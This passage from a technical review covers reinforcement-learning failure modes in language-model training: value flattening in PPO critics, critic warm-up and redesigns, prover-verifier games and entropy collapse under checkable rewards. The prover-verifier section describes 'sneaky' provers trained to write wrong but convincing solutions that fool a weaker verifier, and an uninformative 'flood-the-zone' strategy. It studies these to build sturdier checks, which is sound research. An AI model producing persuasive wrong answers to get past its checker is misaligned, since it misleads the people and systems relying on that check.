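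A single response provides only R, not the value at each token, so PPO trains the critic to minimize the squared difference between vₜ and R, averaged over all tokens. If a 1,000-token answer is wrong, the target is 0 for every token, including those before the mistake.

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that equal targets do not imply equal values. In one of its examples, a response went from a correct step to the false claim that an equation had only one solution. When the policy continued many times from before and after the claim, its success rate fell by 0.992, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

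### Splitting the critic's loss

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, named this fault *value flattening* and traced part of it to the squared error. Let v̄ be the average prediction over a response of T tokens. Each error then has two parts:

vₜ − R = (vₜ − v̄) + (v̄ − R)

Squaring this produces a cross term, 2(vₜ − v̄)(v̄ − R). It adds up to zero over the response, because deviations from an average always do. What remains is

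(1/T) Σ(vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(vₜ − v̄)²

The loss is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions within the response. For a given average, the loss is therefore lowest when all the predictions are the same.

Suppose the true values before the four steps of a response are 0.6, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, where the drop is due to a mistake in the second step. One critic predicts these values exactly, and another predicts their average, 0.4, before every step.

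| Predictions | Final reward | Error of the average | Variance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.095 | 0.255 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.6, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.095 | 0.455 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |

The flat critic has the lower loss whichever way the response ends, even though the other critic is exactly right. The variance term has the opposite effect of a variance floor.

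### The best critic is not flat

It would be wrong to conclude that the objective favours flat critics in general. If a state has value V, the expected squared error of a prediction v is

(v − V)² + V(1 − V)

The second part does not depend on the critic, so the true value function V has the lowest loss when averaged over enough continuations.

The variance term remains, but the other term more than offsets it. Suppose a policy takes one step, which is right half the time, then succeeds with probability 0.9 after a right step and 0.1 after a wrong one. The critic makes one prediction before the step and one after it.

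| Critic | Before | After a right step | After a wrong step | Error of the average | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The accurate critic's variance adds 0.04 to its loss, but its average prediction follows the outcome, which reduces the loss by 0.12. The flat critic cannot get the same reduction because it has no information about the outcome before the step. In the four-step example, the flat critic predicted 0.4 from the start, which already accounted for the later mistake.

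Value flattening is therefore a collapse in training, and finite data can contribute to it. Long responses rarely share more than their first few tokens, so almost every state in the training data occurs only once. A large enough critic could memorize each response's outcome and predict it at every token after the response diverges from the others. Its training loss would be close to zero, lower than that of the true value function, and its predictions would be almost constant within each response.

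### Measuring value flattening

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter language model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At 19 intermediate points in each of 64 responses, they had the policy generate 128 to 256 continuations and used the share that were correct as a close estimate of the value at that point. These estimates often changed sharply between neighbouring points, but the critic's predictions barely changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. The pattern appeared throughout training, in both correct and incorrect responses.

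As training went on, the critic became better at separating correct responses from incorrect ones, but its predictions varied less within each response. A critic that was memorizing outcomes would behave this way, though the measurements don't prove that this one was. Wang and colleagues checked only whether the critic's predictions moved in the right direction between points. They did so 50.34 percent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91 percent at the last, no better than chance.

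Li and colleagues also found flattening in FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into a hole. The value of a square is the probability of reaching the goal from it. When they enlarged the grid and kept the training settings fixed, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate. This supports the view that too little training causes the flattening, since the same amount of experience covers each square of a larger grid less thoroughly.

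A further cause may be the similarity of neighbouring states. Two successive states in a response differ by one token, so the critic represents them almost identically. If its last layer computes v = w · h, where h is the representation and w the weights, the gradient at one token is

2(v − R)h

If two neighbouring states have h = (1, 0.1) and h = (1, −0.1) and equal errors, their gradients add up to a multiple of (2, 0). The update changes only the first weight, which moves both predictions together. It doesn't change the second weight, the only one that can distinguish the two states. In Qwen3-4B-Base, Li and colleagues found that gradients from nearby tokens were very similar and became less similar with distance.

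A flat critic does not change the policy's average update in the simplest version of PPO. Subtracting any number that doesn't depend on the next token leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of the possible tokens add up to 1. A flat critic does harm because its errors add noise in finite batches, and noisy advantages can make PPO's limits on update size take effect at the wrong tokens.

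### Training the critic on a few tokens

Li and colleagues propose a remedy, SP³O, that computes the critic's loss only at 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through a response. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens have a fourth point at 95 percent. The critic still makes a prediction at every token, and the policy's objective does not change.

Value error fell by 36, 11 and 21 percent at the three points. SP³O trains the critic at these same points, so the improvement elsewhere may be smaller. The median effective rank of the critic's representations within a response rose from 4.33 to 5.63, so they varied along more directions. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests and six tests of other kinds of reasoning.

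| Model | Tests | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 37.60 | 39.26 | 45.57 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Other reasoning | 51.95 | 56.44 | 59.28 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics | 48.50 | 47.91 | 50.51 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Other reasoning | 64.38 | 64.91 | 66.37 |

The gains over PPO were about 8 and 7 points for the smaller model but only 2 points for the larger one, which scored slightly lower with SP³O on two of the thirteen tests.

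Using fewer points does not by itself explain these gains. With three points placed at random, the smaller model scored 36.59 in mathematics, slightly below ordinary PPO. This makes sense because the loss at random points equals, on average, the loss over the whole response, including the variance term, so random placement is a noisier version of the usual training. Fixed points at 20, 50 and 80 percent scored 44.65, close to the best result. Li and colleagues attribute this to the wide spacing, which avoids repeated updates from similar states, and found that the benefit largely disappeared with 16 or 64 points. But fixed points also exclude the opening of every response, where the outcome is often least certain and R is a noisy target. The experiments do not separate these two explanations.

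The end of the response needs its own point. Without the point at 95 percent, the score was 44.10 and 18.33 percent of outputs were repetitive, compared with 1.12 percent when that point was included.

### Critic warm-up

The PPO runs that showed value flattening had already used *critic warm-up*, which trains the critic before the policy starts to change. Li and colleagues warmed up the critic for 20 batches. Warm-up was designed for a different fault. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that soon after training on long mathematical answers began, the answers became much shorter and accuracy fell.

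Developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, which has learned to score only finished answers. The critic tends to give unfinished text a lower score the earlier the text breaks off. Its prediction therefore rises as an answer grows, whatever the policy writes, and these apparent gains add up to large advantages for early tokens. The policy then learns to write short answers. Before training the policy, Yuan and colleagues corrected the critic's predictions by keeping the policy fixed and training the critic on the final rewards for the policy's answers until the critic stopped improving.

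Their method, VC-PPO, also changes how the critic's targets depend on λ, a number between 0 and 1. If λ is below 1, the target for a token mixes R with the critic's own later predictions. For a critic that outputs a constant c, the target n steps before the final token is

c + λⁿ(R − c)

With λ = 0.95 and n = 100, λⁿ is about 0.006, so the constant critic almost matches its own target. This resembles two encoders trained only to match each other's outputs, although the last few tokens still pull the critic toward R. VC-PPO sets λ to 1 for the critic, so every target is R, and keeps a lower λ for the policy. Together with warm-up, this raised PPO's score on the AIME mathematics exam from 5.6 to 49.0. Using the same target at every token also creates the setting in which Li and colleagues later found value flattening.

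Developers usually judge warm-up by *explained variance*,

1 − Var(target − v) / Var(target)

which is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for a constant critic and negative for a critic worse than a constant. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a 122-billion-parameter agent to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. With warm-up, explained variance settled between 0.71 and 0.86. In an earlier run without it, explained variance started at −33.6 and was negative for 30 of 58 recorded steps, but that run also used different tasks and rewards. In smaller experiments, raising the critic's learning rate lifted explained variance from −39 to 0.11, yet the policy's reward stayed flat.

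Explained variance cannot detect value flattening. When all the targets in a response are equal, a critic that outputs the final reward at every token scores 1, while the true values in the one-step example score only 0.32. The measure can also mislead when λ is below 1. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) saw it approach 1 while policy training was still unstable, because the critic was largely predicting its own earlier output.

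Qi and colleagues found no benefit from warm-up in a test on 1,460 problems, though they used it in larger runs. They restrict the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards, train it on final rewards, and sometimes show it the reference answer, which the policy never sees. In the small test, the reference answer sped up learning, but accuracy on new problems began to fall sooner. They also stopped dividing advantages by their standard deviation, a step that magnifies noise when a policy is near its best performance. *EasyPPO* (2026) instead adjusts the critic's loss for noise after warm-up, and reports that predictions and rewards improved together.

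### Critics that reason and critics that add up changes

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, blame the critic's architecture. An ordinary critic computes its prediction in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Work in complexity theory shows that some value functions need more sequential computation than such a network is believed to be able to do, however wide it is. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't prove that the values of mathematical answers are that hard to compute.

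Their experiments give it some support. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one fixed policy. The larger critics were no more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied widely with the random seed.

The *generative critic* writes out its reasoning before it gives a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt states the policy's size and recent success rate. On the training problems, the generative critic's squared error was 0.053 and an ordinary critic's was 0.067. It picked the best of eight possible next steps 33.2 percent of the time, compared with 20.4 percent for the ordinary critic and 12.5 percent for guessing. The policy's average score on six mathematics tests was 51.90 with the generative critic and 50.39 with VC-PPO. Each round of training used about 2.1 times the resources of a PPO round.

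TPPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps an ordinary network but has it predict changes in value. Write the value as odds, V/(1 − V). By Bayes' rule, each new token multiplies the odds by

P(token | success) / P(token | failure)

If the value is 0.5 and the policy is nine times as likely to write the next token in successful responses as in failed ones, the odds of success go from 1 to 9 and the value becomes 0.9. The logarithms of these factors add up, so the TPPO critic outputs one number per token, sums them and converts the total into a probability. The value could still stay the same throughout a response, since every number after the first could be zero.

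For a fixed policy, TPPO predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.7 percent for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. Switching an ordinary critic from squared error to that loss had made almost no difference. Although the gain in accuracy was small, TPPO's average scores were higher than PPO's by 7.0 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 8.4 points for Qwen3-8B-Base. Small improvements in predicting direction may add up over thousands of tokens, but the new design could also help training in some other way.

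No experiment compares all these methods on the same data. SP³O and TPPO improve policies without giving the critic extra reasoning, which suggests that limited computation is not the only obstacle. The evidence of better predictions is strongest for generative critics, but their effect on the final policy was smaller.

### Verifiers that learn nothing from a prover

Some training setups can lead a verifier to give the same output for every input, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied a weak verifier that learns to judge the messages of a stronger prover. The verifier's loss is low when it answers a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover's loss is low when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct.

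Suppose a verifier must decide whether a large number is composite, meaning it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Half of the numbers it sees are composite and the rest are prime. The verifier can divide but cannot find factors, and a prover can send it one number as a message. A good verifier answers "yes" if the message is a factor other than 1 and the number itself, and "no" otherwise. It is *complete*, because the prover can get a "yes" for every composite number, and *sound*, because no message gets a "yes" for a prime.

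If p is the verifier's probability of "yes", its loss is −log p for a composite number and −log(1 − p) for a prime. The prover's loss is always −log p. Whether training leads to the good verifier depends on the order in which the prover picks its strategy, the verifier picks its strategy, and the problem becomes known. For neural networks, a strategy is a set of weights. An outcome is an equilibrium if neither side can lower its loss by changing its strategy, given the order of moves.

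| Order | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Problem, then both at once | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, verifier, prover | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, prover, verifier | Trivial verifier |
| Prover, problem, verifier | Trivial verifier |
| Both at once, then problem | Verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, verifier, problem | Prover conveys nothing |
| Verifier, prover, problem | None |
| Verifier, problem, prover | None |

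A *trivial verifier* can arise whenever the verifier picks its strategy after seeing the problem. Suppose the problem is to decide whether 91 is composite. A verifier that always answers "yes" has zero loss, even though it checks nothing and would be wrong about 97. A verifier that checks the prover's proposed factor also has zero loss if the prover sends 7, so the two are tied and training can collapse to the constant one.

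When the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, before seeing the problem, the verifier may ignore the prover and always output 0.5. The prover then gains nothing from sending real factors and may as well send random numbers. If it does, the verifier can hardly do better than always outputting 0.5. Both would do better only if the prover's messages and the verifier's test changed together, so this useless arrangement is stable. The verifier's loss is 0.69, but it would be zero if the prover sent real factors and the verifier checked them.

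If the prover commits first, its loss is lower when its messages are uninformative. Honest factors would let the verifier output, say, 0.99 for composite numbers and 0.01 for primes, and the prover's average loss would be about 2.31, mostly because of the primes. With uninformative messages, the verifier outputs 0.5 for everything and the prover's loss is only 0.69. Anil and colleagues call this strategy "flood-the-zone", after the political tactic of spreading so much misinformation that people cannot tell what is true.

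### Why the verifier should commit first

All these failures disappear if the verifier commits first, before the problem is known, and takes the prover's response into account. If it commits to accepting only proper factors, the prover's best response is to send a factor whenever one exists, and the verifier's loss is zero. Ignoring the prover is no longer an equilibrium because it would give a loss of 0.69, and a constant answer would be wrong for half of the numbers. Anil and colleagues prove that in these two orders, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. The proof assumes that the verifier can carry out such a protocol and that the prover always finds its best response.

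Computing that best response during training takes a lot of compute, so Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in turn, as if both moved at once. They then froze the verifier and kept optimizing the prover against it to test whether the verifier could have safely committed first. One task was to report the colour of a plus sign hidden in a grid of red and blue squares. The verifier could see only part of the grid, so the prover had to indicate where to look.

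The frozen verifier accepted every true claim and rejected at least 99 percent of false ones. A verifier trained with a prover that was always helpful also accepted every true claim, but it accepted every false one too. (The tables call the second measure precision, which cannot be zero when a verifier accepts all true claims. The captions call it specificity, the share of false claims rejected, and that must be what they show.)

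A verifier paired only with a helpful partner therefore has little incentive to check anything. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) finds the same in a game where one model searches for evidence and another decides whether to accept it. Without a "sneaky" searcher, the acceptance threshold falls to zero at equilibrium, and the helpful searcher supplies only the easiest evidence.

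### Language models as provers and verifiers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to grade-school mathematics. A single large model played both a helpful prover, rewarded for correct and convincing solutions, and a sneaky prover, rewarded for wrong but convincing ones. The verifier was a much smaller model. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier and then trained the prover against it, roughly following the verifier-first order.

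The verifier learned from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, with a log loss on the difference between their scores. Constant output is not optimal under this loss if the verifier can tell any of the solutions apart. The sneaky solutions from earlier rounds made it harder for the verifier to rely on superficial differences.

The sneaky prover generally needed more training to fool the verifier as the rounds went on. Verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by training compute, withstood every attack after the initial round. Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and verifiers the same size as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poorly chosen settings could also explain these two failures.

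A verifier's scores can also vary for the wrong reason. Kirchner and colleagues trained a helpful prover to write correct solutions that a verifier would score highly, and a sneaky prover to do the same with incorrect solutions. When the reward put correctness or incorrectness ahead of the verifier's score, the verifier's robustness no longer rose steadily. They suspect that the provers had developed distinct styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. A different reward worked better. It gave a fixed penalty to any solution with a below-average score, which pushed both provers toward solutions that the verifier scored highly.

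The game also made solutions easier for people to check. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each one. When the researchers trained a prover only for correctness, its solutions became hard to judge. The helpful prover's final solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct. But the correctness-only prover was more accurate still, at roughly 80 percent compared with 60 percent for the helpful prover. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a *legibility tax*.

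*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids most of the tax by dividing the prover's work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check. A sneaky translator argues for wrong answers. Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier commits first, the equilibria are exactly those in which the translator keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. In their experiment, the solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the translator 56.9 percent, compared with 22.3 percent for a prover trained in the ordinary game. That prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may account for part of the difference. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

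## Loss of entropy in reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

A policy can collapse even when the verifier marks every answer correctly. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, a policy that repeats one correct answer gets the same reward as a policy that gives many different correct ones, and training often moves toward repetition. The policy's entropy falls, sometimes almost to zero. Even if the trained model solves more problems on the first attempt, it may solve fewer than before when given 64 attempts at each.

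### Ties between correct answers

Suppose the model before reinforcement learning (the base model) outputs A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and only A and B are correct.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | Entropy | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 0 |
| Base proportions kept | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
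| Even split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

The last four policies all earn the maximum reward, as does any other mixture of A and B. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a problem with two or more correct answers always has infinitely many best policies, all with the same expected reward. A policy can therefore collapse onto one correct answer without losing any reward.

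Adding a KL penalty leaves only one best policy. As in the derivation of DPO, this policy multiplies each base probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A and B have the same reward, so they get the same factor, and A stays four times as likely as B.

| β | A | B | C | D | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.585 | 0.146 | 0.161 | 0.108 | 73.1% |
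| 0.5 | 0.705 | 0.176 | 0.072 | 0.048 | 88.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.795 | 0.199 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 99.3% |

As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the 0.8/0.2 mix. Dymetman calls this limit the *filtered model*, because it is the base model with the wrong answers removed, and proves that it is closer to the base model than any other fully correct policy. At exactly β = 0, however, all fully correct policies tie again. Just above zero, the filtered model has only a slight advantage. With β = 0.01, it scores 0.993, while always giving A scores 0.991.

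### Why a limited model still concentrates

The filtered model is the best policy only if the network can represent it. Repeating one answer is easy, since the network only has to make one token nearly certain at each position. Keeping all the correct answers in the same proportions as the base model requires coordinated changes wherever two answers diverge. Dymetman cites proofs that ordinary language models cannot always do this.

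Suppose a network can give both A and B only if it also gives a wrong answer 2 percent of the time. Its best mixed policy then gives A with probability 0.784, B with probability 0.196, and the two wrong answers with probabilities 0.012 and 0.008. This policy has a KL divergence of 0.60 from the base model.

| β | Score of the mixed policy | Score of always A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.920 | 0.908 |
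| 0.01 | 0.974 | 0.991 |

When β is below about 0.06, the small difference in accuracy outweighs the KL penalty, so the collapsed policy is optimal for this network. A developer who lowers β to get more correct answers also makes collapse more likely.

Dymetman demonstrated the effect with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched, so 9 of the 27 sequences were correct. The policy conditioned each token only on the one before it, so it could not compare the last token with the first. At β = 0.2, the three sequences that repeat a single token made up 97 percent of its output. At β = 0.1, just one of them made up 97 percent, and the policy's entropy was 0.22, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model.

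A policy that could see both earlier tokens, and so could represent the filtered model, also collapsed at small β when training started from the base model. This collapse arose in training, and starting from a solution for a larger β greatly reduced it. As Dymetman says, the argument about limited networks is a qualitative prediction, and the experiment is tiny.

One alternative reverses the KL divergence. With p for the filtered model and π for the policy, the loss is

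Σ p(y) log(p(y)/π(y))

This grows without limit as the probability of any correct answer approaches zero. It is 0.02 for the mixed policy above and infinite for a policy that always gives A. But this protection can greatly limit the gain in accuracy. In the three-token experiment, the policy that minimized this loss was correct only 39 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the base model.

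### How training breaks the tie

Even without noise or a limited network, ordinary gradient steps favour the correct answer that is already more likely. If each output has its own logit and the policy succeeds with probability s, the gradient for a correct output with probability p is p(1 − s). In the example, A's logit therefore rises four times as fast as B's. The table shows the result of following the exact gradient in very small steps with no KL penalty.

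| Chance of a correct answer | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 99% | 0.976 | 0.014 |

B's probability approaches zero as the success rate approaches 100 percent, even though B is always correct.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that the ideal update under a KL restriction multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, which keeps their proportions. They identify sampling noise as another reason why real training does not do this. Suppose two correct answers each have probability 0.5, and chance decides which one a batch favours. The probabilities become either 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.4 and 0.6. On average neither answer has gained, but the entropy has fallen from 0.693 to 0.673 in both cases.

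Huang and colleagues prove a general version for a policy that trains repeatedly on its own samples with a reward of 1 for every answer. If entropy is a concave function of the weights along each possible update, the expected entropy falls, although a single update can raise it. The same holds with a reward of −1 for every answer, which is surprising because those updates most often lower the probability of the most likely answers. In their experiments, subtracting a baseline from the reward, as GRPO does, slowed the loss of entropy. This supports the explanation, because a baseline makes updates less noisy.

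### Covariance between probability and advantage

In 2025, Ganqu Cui and colleagues gave a formula for how one update changes the entropy of the next token. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, restate it as

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(v), Δz(v))

where v is a token drawn from the policy and Δz(v) is the change in its logit. In one simplified model of training, Δz is the learning rate η times the token's advantage. Entropy then falls when likely tokens have high advantages and unlikely tokens have low ones.

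Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If only the likely token leads to a correct answer, the advantages are 0.1 and −0.9, the covariance is 0.198, and the entropy falls by about 0.198η. If only the unlikely token leads to a correct answer, the signs reverse and the entropy rises by the same amount. A pretrained model that already tends to choose well therefore loses entropy more often than it gains it.

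Yu and colleagues tested the formula on 44 pairs of successive checkpoints, and it correctly predicted the direction of the change in entropy for 42 of them. The typical error in the size of the change was 13 percent. The formula gives the same result whether the lost alternatives were right or wrong, so it does not show whether a fall in entropy is harmful.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The final entropy was 0.018 with GRPO, 0.015 when they removed all tokens with negative advantages, and 0.884 when they removed all tokens with positive advantages. They conclude that positive advantages are the main cause of the entropy loss, because the policy samples likely tokens most often and a positive advantage makes them even more likely. The high entropy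 of the last run does not contradict the result of Huang and colleagues, whose policy received −1 for correct and incorrect answers alike, so its average update was zero.

### A fitted curve for entropy and performance

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to the relation between entropy H and benchmark performance R:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, performance is 0.37 at an entropy of 0.5 and rises to 0.5 at an entropy of zero. On this view, a policy improves by losing entropy, and its performance stops rising at b − a, when entropy reaches zero.

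Part of this relation follows from accuracy alone. Huang and colleagues split the entropy of a policy's whole answers into

H = h(s) + s H(correct) + (1 − s) H(wrong)

where s is the success rate, h(s) is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be correct, and the last two entropies measure the variety within each group. The base model in the example has 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 1.28. The filtered model has only H(correct), which is 0.50. Its entropy has fallen by 0.78 although the variety among its correct answers is unchanged. Moving from the filtered model to always giving A loses the remaining 0.50, and only this part removes correct alternatives.

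In Huang and colleagues' models, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones, so rising accuracy alone lowered overall entropy. Jin and colleagues found that accuracy can also rise without a loss of entropy. When they held entropy near its original value of 0.37, accuracy on the AIME 2024 exam kept rising and passed that of the run without entropy control.

### The two clipping limits

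PPO and GRPO limit how far a token's probability can move on one batch of answers. If r is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the batch, the objective for that token is

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) A)

where clip keeps r between the two limits. A token with a positive advantage stops getting updates once r exceeds 1 + ε_high, and a token with a negative advantage stops once r falls below 1 − ε_low. Both settings are commonly 0.2.

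The upper limit restricts rare tokens most. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before its updates stop, while a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. The upper limit therefore lowers entropy, because the probabilities of likely tokens can keep growing while those of rare tokens are held back. The lower limit raises entropy because it stops updates to the rare token at about 0.008, which protects it from elimination.

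*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves both effects in its title for simplified updates when one token has almost all the probability. This condition often holds in language models. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78 percent of positions before training and 92 percent after 360 steps. Entropy still fell when rewards were assigned at random and both clipping limits were 0.2. Entropy stayed roughly constant in a network with random weights, whose output was close to uniform.

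Park and colleagues measured the effect on variety by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with correct rewards and testing it on four sets of mathematics problems. Pass@32 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 32 attempts.

| Clipping | Pass@32 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |

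Removing the upper limit let the model solve more problems over many attempts without lowering its average accuracy. The figures are averages over three runs, which differed by several points.

### Repeated updates and entropy flow

Clipping has no effect on the first update after the policy generates a batch, because every r is 1. It matters only when developers reuse the batch for more updates, which saves the compute needed to generate new answers. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, final entropy was 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. More updates raised the training reward, but average test accuracy rose by less than one point and pass@64 fell from 74.4 to 71.3 percent. When they raised the upper limit to 0.28, extra updates increased the entropy instead. Reusing a batch seems to amplify clipping's effect on entropy, whether that effect is a decrease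 or an increase.

Making only one update per batch does not always prevent entropy collapse. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares runs with one and eight updates per batch, using the same model and problems. In both runs, entropy dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero. The single-update run still had higher average accuracy, at 50.1 percent compared with 45.5 percent. Its learning rate was also about 2.8 times as high, so the gain may not come only from fresh data.

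Xu and colleagues explain the fall as an *entropy flow*, the sum of many small changes from individual tokens. They estimate the change from each token as proportional to

−A(1 − π)²(log π + H)

where π is the token's probability and H is the entropy at that position. Since the square is never negative, the sign depends on the advantage and on whether π is above exp(−H). For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, H is 0.80 and the threshold is 0.45. Reinforcing the first token lowers the entropy, while reinforcing either of the others raises it. A negative advantage reverses both effects. In the GRPO runs, the changes that lowered entropy outweighed those that raised it, most strongly in the first 50 steps.

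Their method, OPEFO, rebalances the two sides in each batch. If D is the total estimated decrease and I the total estimated increase, it sets

λ = (D − I)/(D + I)

and multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the entropy-lowering ones by 1 − λ. With D = 3 and I = 1, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5.

### Comparing the controls

The oldest control is an *entropy bonus*, which adds α times the entropy to the objective. Its strength is hard to set when the vocabulary is large. Suppose one token out of 100,000 raises the chance of success by 0.1 and the rest are useless. With α = 0.01, the best policy picks the useful token only 18 percent of the time, because the bonus for spreading probability over so many tokens outweighs the lost reward. With α = 0.005, it picks the useful token 99.98 percent of the time. The bonus also favours an even split between A and B, whatever the base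 model's proportions were.

An *adaptive entropy floor* applies the entropy bonus only while entropy is below a threshold, increasing α step by step during that time. Clip-Cov, from Cui and colleagues, blocks updates from the few tokens with the highest covariance, while their KL-Cov adds a KL penalty to those tokens.

Jin and colleagues and Xu and colleagues tested several of these controls on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same training problems. Jin and colleagues averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks and Xu and colleagues over six, so accuracy is comparable only within a column. Except where noted in the table, Jin and colleagues made four updates per batch.

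| Method | Final entropy (Jin) | Accuracy (Jin) | Pass@64 (Jin) | Accuracy (Xu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 45.5% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 50.1% |
| Entropy bonus | | | | 47.8% |
| Entropy floor at 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% | |
| Entropy floor at 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | |
| Upper clipping limit raised | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 49.8% |
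| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 50.7% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 50.5% |
| OPEFO | | | | 52.4% |

In the tests by Jin and colleagues, the controls prevented entropy collapse and raised pass@64 by 1 to 5 points, but accuracy hardly changed. Blocking a small random selection of tokens with positive advantages gave 44.9 percent accuracy and 73.1 percent pass@64. Choosing tokens by covariance may therefore help with coverage, but random selection did almost as well on accuracy. Jin and colleagues also proposed adjusting the weight of positive advantages to hold entropy near 0.2, which gave their best accuracy, 45.7 percent, and 73.2 percent pass@64.

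OPEFO had the highest accuracy in the tests by Xu and colleagues. It also did best on a second model, Qwen3-4B-Base, scoring 51.9 percent compared with 50.1 percent for GRPO with one update. The scores for all methods are probably too high, because the researchers chose each method's best checkpoint by its results on the test benchmarks. When they fixed the balancing coefficient at its average value of 0.001, accuracy was 49.8 percent, no better than GRPO with one update. Any benefit must therefore come from adapting the coefficient to each batch.

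The entropy bonus caused the opposite problem to entropy collapse. After about 400 steps, entropy and answer length rose sharply, and the final model solved only 50.1 percent of the AIME 2024 problems in 32 attempts. GRPO with one update solved 61.3 percent even though its entropy had collapsed, so the higher entropy in the bonus run evidently did not produce more useful variety.

### Protecting variety among correct answers

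All these controls act on total entropy or on individual tokens, so they do not distinguish variety among correct answers from variety among wrong ones. Huang and colleagues propose a penalty, *conditional KL*, that compares only the policy's correct answers with the reference model's, after rescaling the probabilities in each set to add up to 1. In the four-output example, conditional KL is 0 for the filtered model and 0.22 for a model that always gives A. The ordinary KL penalty is 0.69 for the filtered model and 0.92 for always giving A, so it also penalizes the policy for becoming accurate.

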